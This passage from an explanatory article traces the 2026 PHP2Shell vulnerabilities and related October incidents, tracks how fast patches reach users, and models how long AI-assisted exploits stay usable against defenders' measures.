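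Criminals have started to automate the same work. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a server that an attacker had left open to the internet. Software on the server compared the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looked for the flaw the patch fixed, drafted an exploit and launched it without human involvement. Google's analysts say such attack software is currently fast but leaves traces that make it easier to catch.

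### PHP2Shell by date

The PHP2Shell flaws show how the four steps can happen out of order. According to the computer scientist Vaishnavi Sundararajan, researchers had suspected since 2004 that such an attack might be possible but couldn't make one work. In 2026 two groups found the flaws with AI. The security firm Calif used OpenAI's models through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI initiative for finding flaws in shared software, and Google's security company Wiz used its own. Both told the PHP Foundation, and everyone agreed to keep the flaws secret until 22 October.

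On 17 October, decoy servers that Amazon runs to attract attackers recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws. Hacktron reports that Amazon doesn't know how the attacker got the details. The details may have leaked early, or somebody may have found the flaws independently.

On 20 October, an anonymous post revealed the existence of two critical PHP flaws and the date they were due to be made public. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that the post didn't explain how the flaws worked, although Sundararajan says implementation details leaked too. That evening, the PHP developers announced they would release the fix the next day, a day early.

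PHP released the patch on 21 October for the four versions it still supports. Hundreds of supposed exploits then appeared online, most likely written by AI, and defenders had to check them even though they didn't work. Cloudflare's chief executive said attempted attacks rose from thousands before the leak to millions afterward.

On 26 October, the security firm Dream Research reported that attackers had taken control of 24 corporate firewalls, two of them at an organisation affiliated with the US government. A firewall's settings page can run on PHP, but few owners think of their firewall as a PHP server. The attackers combined PHP2Shell with a separate Linux flaw to get full control. The firm saw signs of AI in the attackers' tools but had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit.

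Confirmed break-ins remained rare. At the time of Hacktron's account, Wiz had not seen a complete, successful attack in its own monitoring data. The need to match an exploit to each server's setup probably protected more people in the first days than fast patching did. Some attackers may have succeeded without anyone noticing.

Wiz's data is also an unusually direct measure of patch installation. In the first week, the number of vulnerable machines exposed to the internet fell by about 67%, but nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one, which can be enough to let an attacker in.

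### The other October incidents

Hacktron tracked four more flaws that became public in the same week as PHP2Shell. The table lists them, but replaces that week's GitLab flaw with an earlier one, because only the earlier one is known to have been used by attackers.

| Software | Fix available | Earliest known attack | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP | 21 October | 17 October | 24 firewalls taken over |
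| Brotli (compression) | 21 October | by 26 October | attacks reported, few details |
| Plex (home media servers) | early August | 17 October | currency-mining software on an unknown number of servers |
| GitLab (code hosting) | 12 October | by 20 October | none confirmed |
| eMudhra (website certificates) | 17 October | none known | none known |

Plex released a fix more than two months before the known attacks, which began about a day after somebody published an explanation of the flaws. Attackers apparently either didn't work out the flaws from the update or didn't try. If attackers used an automated system to read every update, users might have less than two months to install the next fix.

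The GitLab case shows how an owner can update promptly and still be vulnerable. Alpine Linux, a widely used version of Linux, runs its own GitLab server. The day after GitLab released the fix, Alpine updated the server but mistakenly installed the version just before the fixed one. An attacker tried to break in on 20 and 21 October.

Alpine upgraded again on 22 October, this time to a version that should have been safe. But its server was still vulnerable, because GitLab had made the fix in its own copy of the programming language Ruby and Alpine's server used the standard copy. Alpine found the problem on 26 October. Its staff saw no evidence that the attacker had got in, but rebuilt the server because they couldn't be sure, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026).

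Similar copies are a problem well beyond GitLab. Many products contain their own PHP or Brotli, and each product's maker has to pass on the fix. By 28 October the Dutch cyber security centre was tracking 757 products that might contain the PHP flaws. It had confirmed 218 as vulnerable and 144 as fixed, and was still investigating 354. In November, a flaw in Java, which many business applications run on, leaked early too. Oracle released a fix the same afternoon, but owners have to replace Java everywhere it is installed, including inside packaged applications, and some common scanning tools won't find it.

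### Systems that never get the fix

PHP's developers don't fix versions older than 8.2. On 20 October, the security company Mallory found about 884,000 internet-facing machines reporting one of those older versions, which was 59% of the machines that reported any version. Some may not have the flaws, and owners of others may be able to install security updates that volunteers produced for older versions.

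Other equipment outlives its support or was never easy to update. SonicWall has told customers to replace one generation of its firewalls immediately. Some internet-connected devices stay in use for 20 years. IAPS points out that industrial plants often run software whose makers no longer issue patches. Ament and colleagues worry particularly about routers and phones, whose updates can take weeks or months to arrive.

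In October 2026, attackers forced the refrigeration at around 700 French supermarkets into defrost. VulnCheck later published 14 flaws in one of the affected families of controllers, each of which gives an attacker full control. Finding flaws in equipment this weak hardly requires a frontier model, and a patch would do little good unless somebody visited each shop to install it.

These systems matter so much to T because faster patching of other machines doesn't remove them. If vulnerable machines kept disappearing at the PHP2Shell rate of 67% a week, only about 1% would remain after four weeks. If a tenth of the machines could never get the fix and the rest disappeared at that rate, about 11% would remain after four weeks, and the total would never fall below 10%. Patching the other machines twice as fast would lower the four-week figure only from 11% to 10%. A real curve would probably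 flatten sooner, because the most careful owners patch first.

### How defenders could shorten the last step

Automatic updates shorten the slowest step. eMudhra had made several of its secret keys so easy to guess that anyone could have used them to impersonate websites. Chrome blocked the affected certificates within two hours, as Hackaday reports, and Mozilla did so in under three, without browser users having to do anything. Other software that relies on the same certificates will take much longer to block them.

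Software makers can also hide a fix until it is ready to ship. Mozilla keeps its discussions of a fixed flaw private until most users have updated, according to its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025). Epoch AI's experiment shows that this isn't enough if the changed code is public. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping the changed code private too and getting it to users faster. This is harder for open-source projects, whose contributors expect to see the code. Attackers can also still compare the old and new software after the release, as Mythos Preview did with Windows.

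Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers finish checking them. These customers get fixes sooner, but they have to test the patches themselves and accept the risk that a patch breaks something.

Defenders can install the most urgent patches first. Of roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities registered by mid-November 2026, the US government had listed only around 200 as known to be under attack. When it listed a flaw in some OpenSSH installations, it gave federal agencies three days to patch it. Prioritising helps defenders after an arsenal leaks, because they can start with the flaws it uses. It helps less against a stolen model, which might write an exploit for any of the 1,100 flaws in a monthly Microsoft release.

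Fewer flaws would mean fewer patches to install. Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting important software in languages such as Rust, which prevent many memory errors, and adding protections that block whole families of exploits. Formal verification offers a stronger guarantee for small pieces of software by proving mathematically that a program meets a written requirement. Anthropic said in October that it had checked more than 100 open-source libraries this way and found bugs that trillions of test runs had missed.

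Sundararajan, who works on formal verification, points out that somebody still has to check that the requirement matches what people intended. A proof also depends on its assumptions about the world being correct. Neither approach helps equipment already in the field. Jason Clinton, an Anthropic engineer, wrote in October that things would get a lot worse before they got better and that defenders needed to hold on for about 18 months. He gave no calculation for that estimate.

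### When T falls faster than production rises

If a thief's system makes g exploits a month and each stays usable for an average of T months, the thief ends up with a stock of about g·T usable exploits. That stock shrinks only if T falls by a larger factor than g rises.

Recent figures suggest that patching is not keeping up with new exploits. Google found that the number of exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026. If one thief's output also doubled, T, the time an exploit stays usable, would have to halve to keep the stock constant. Verizon instead found that the median time to install a fix rose by about a third. Together, the two changes would multiply the stock by about 2.7. This estimate is crude because the two measurements cover different periods and Google counted everybody's exploits, not one thief's.

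Patching can itself raise g, because a capable model can use each fix to find the flaw it corrects. Microsoft published about eleven times as many fixes in November 2026 as in an average month of 2025. If a thief's output grew in proportion, T would have to fall from 43 days to about four to offset the increase. Output probably wouldn't grow that much, since most flaws are of little use to an attacker.

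An exploit made from a published fix is usable only from when it is finished until the target updates, so defenders are better off when updates arrive almost as fast as attackers can write exploits. The table gives the usable period in days for the fastest and slowest times in Epoch AI's experiment.

| Days from public fix to installed update | Exploit takes 48 hours | Exploit takes 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
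| 19 | 17 | 18.5 |
| 7 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | none | 0.5 |

Cutting the wait from seven days to three, a 57% reduction, shortens the usable life of the slower exploit by 80%. This gain depends on attackers not speeding up too, and Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in under an hour.

So T could fall faster than production rises for software that updates itself within a day or two, if its maker keeps fixes private until the update installs and few users are stuck on old versions. Browsers come closest to meeting these conditions. Fewer flaws in new code would also help, by lowering g. Hospitals, factories and owners of old phones meet almost none of these conditions, and a thief who can choose targets will look there.
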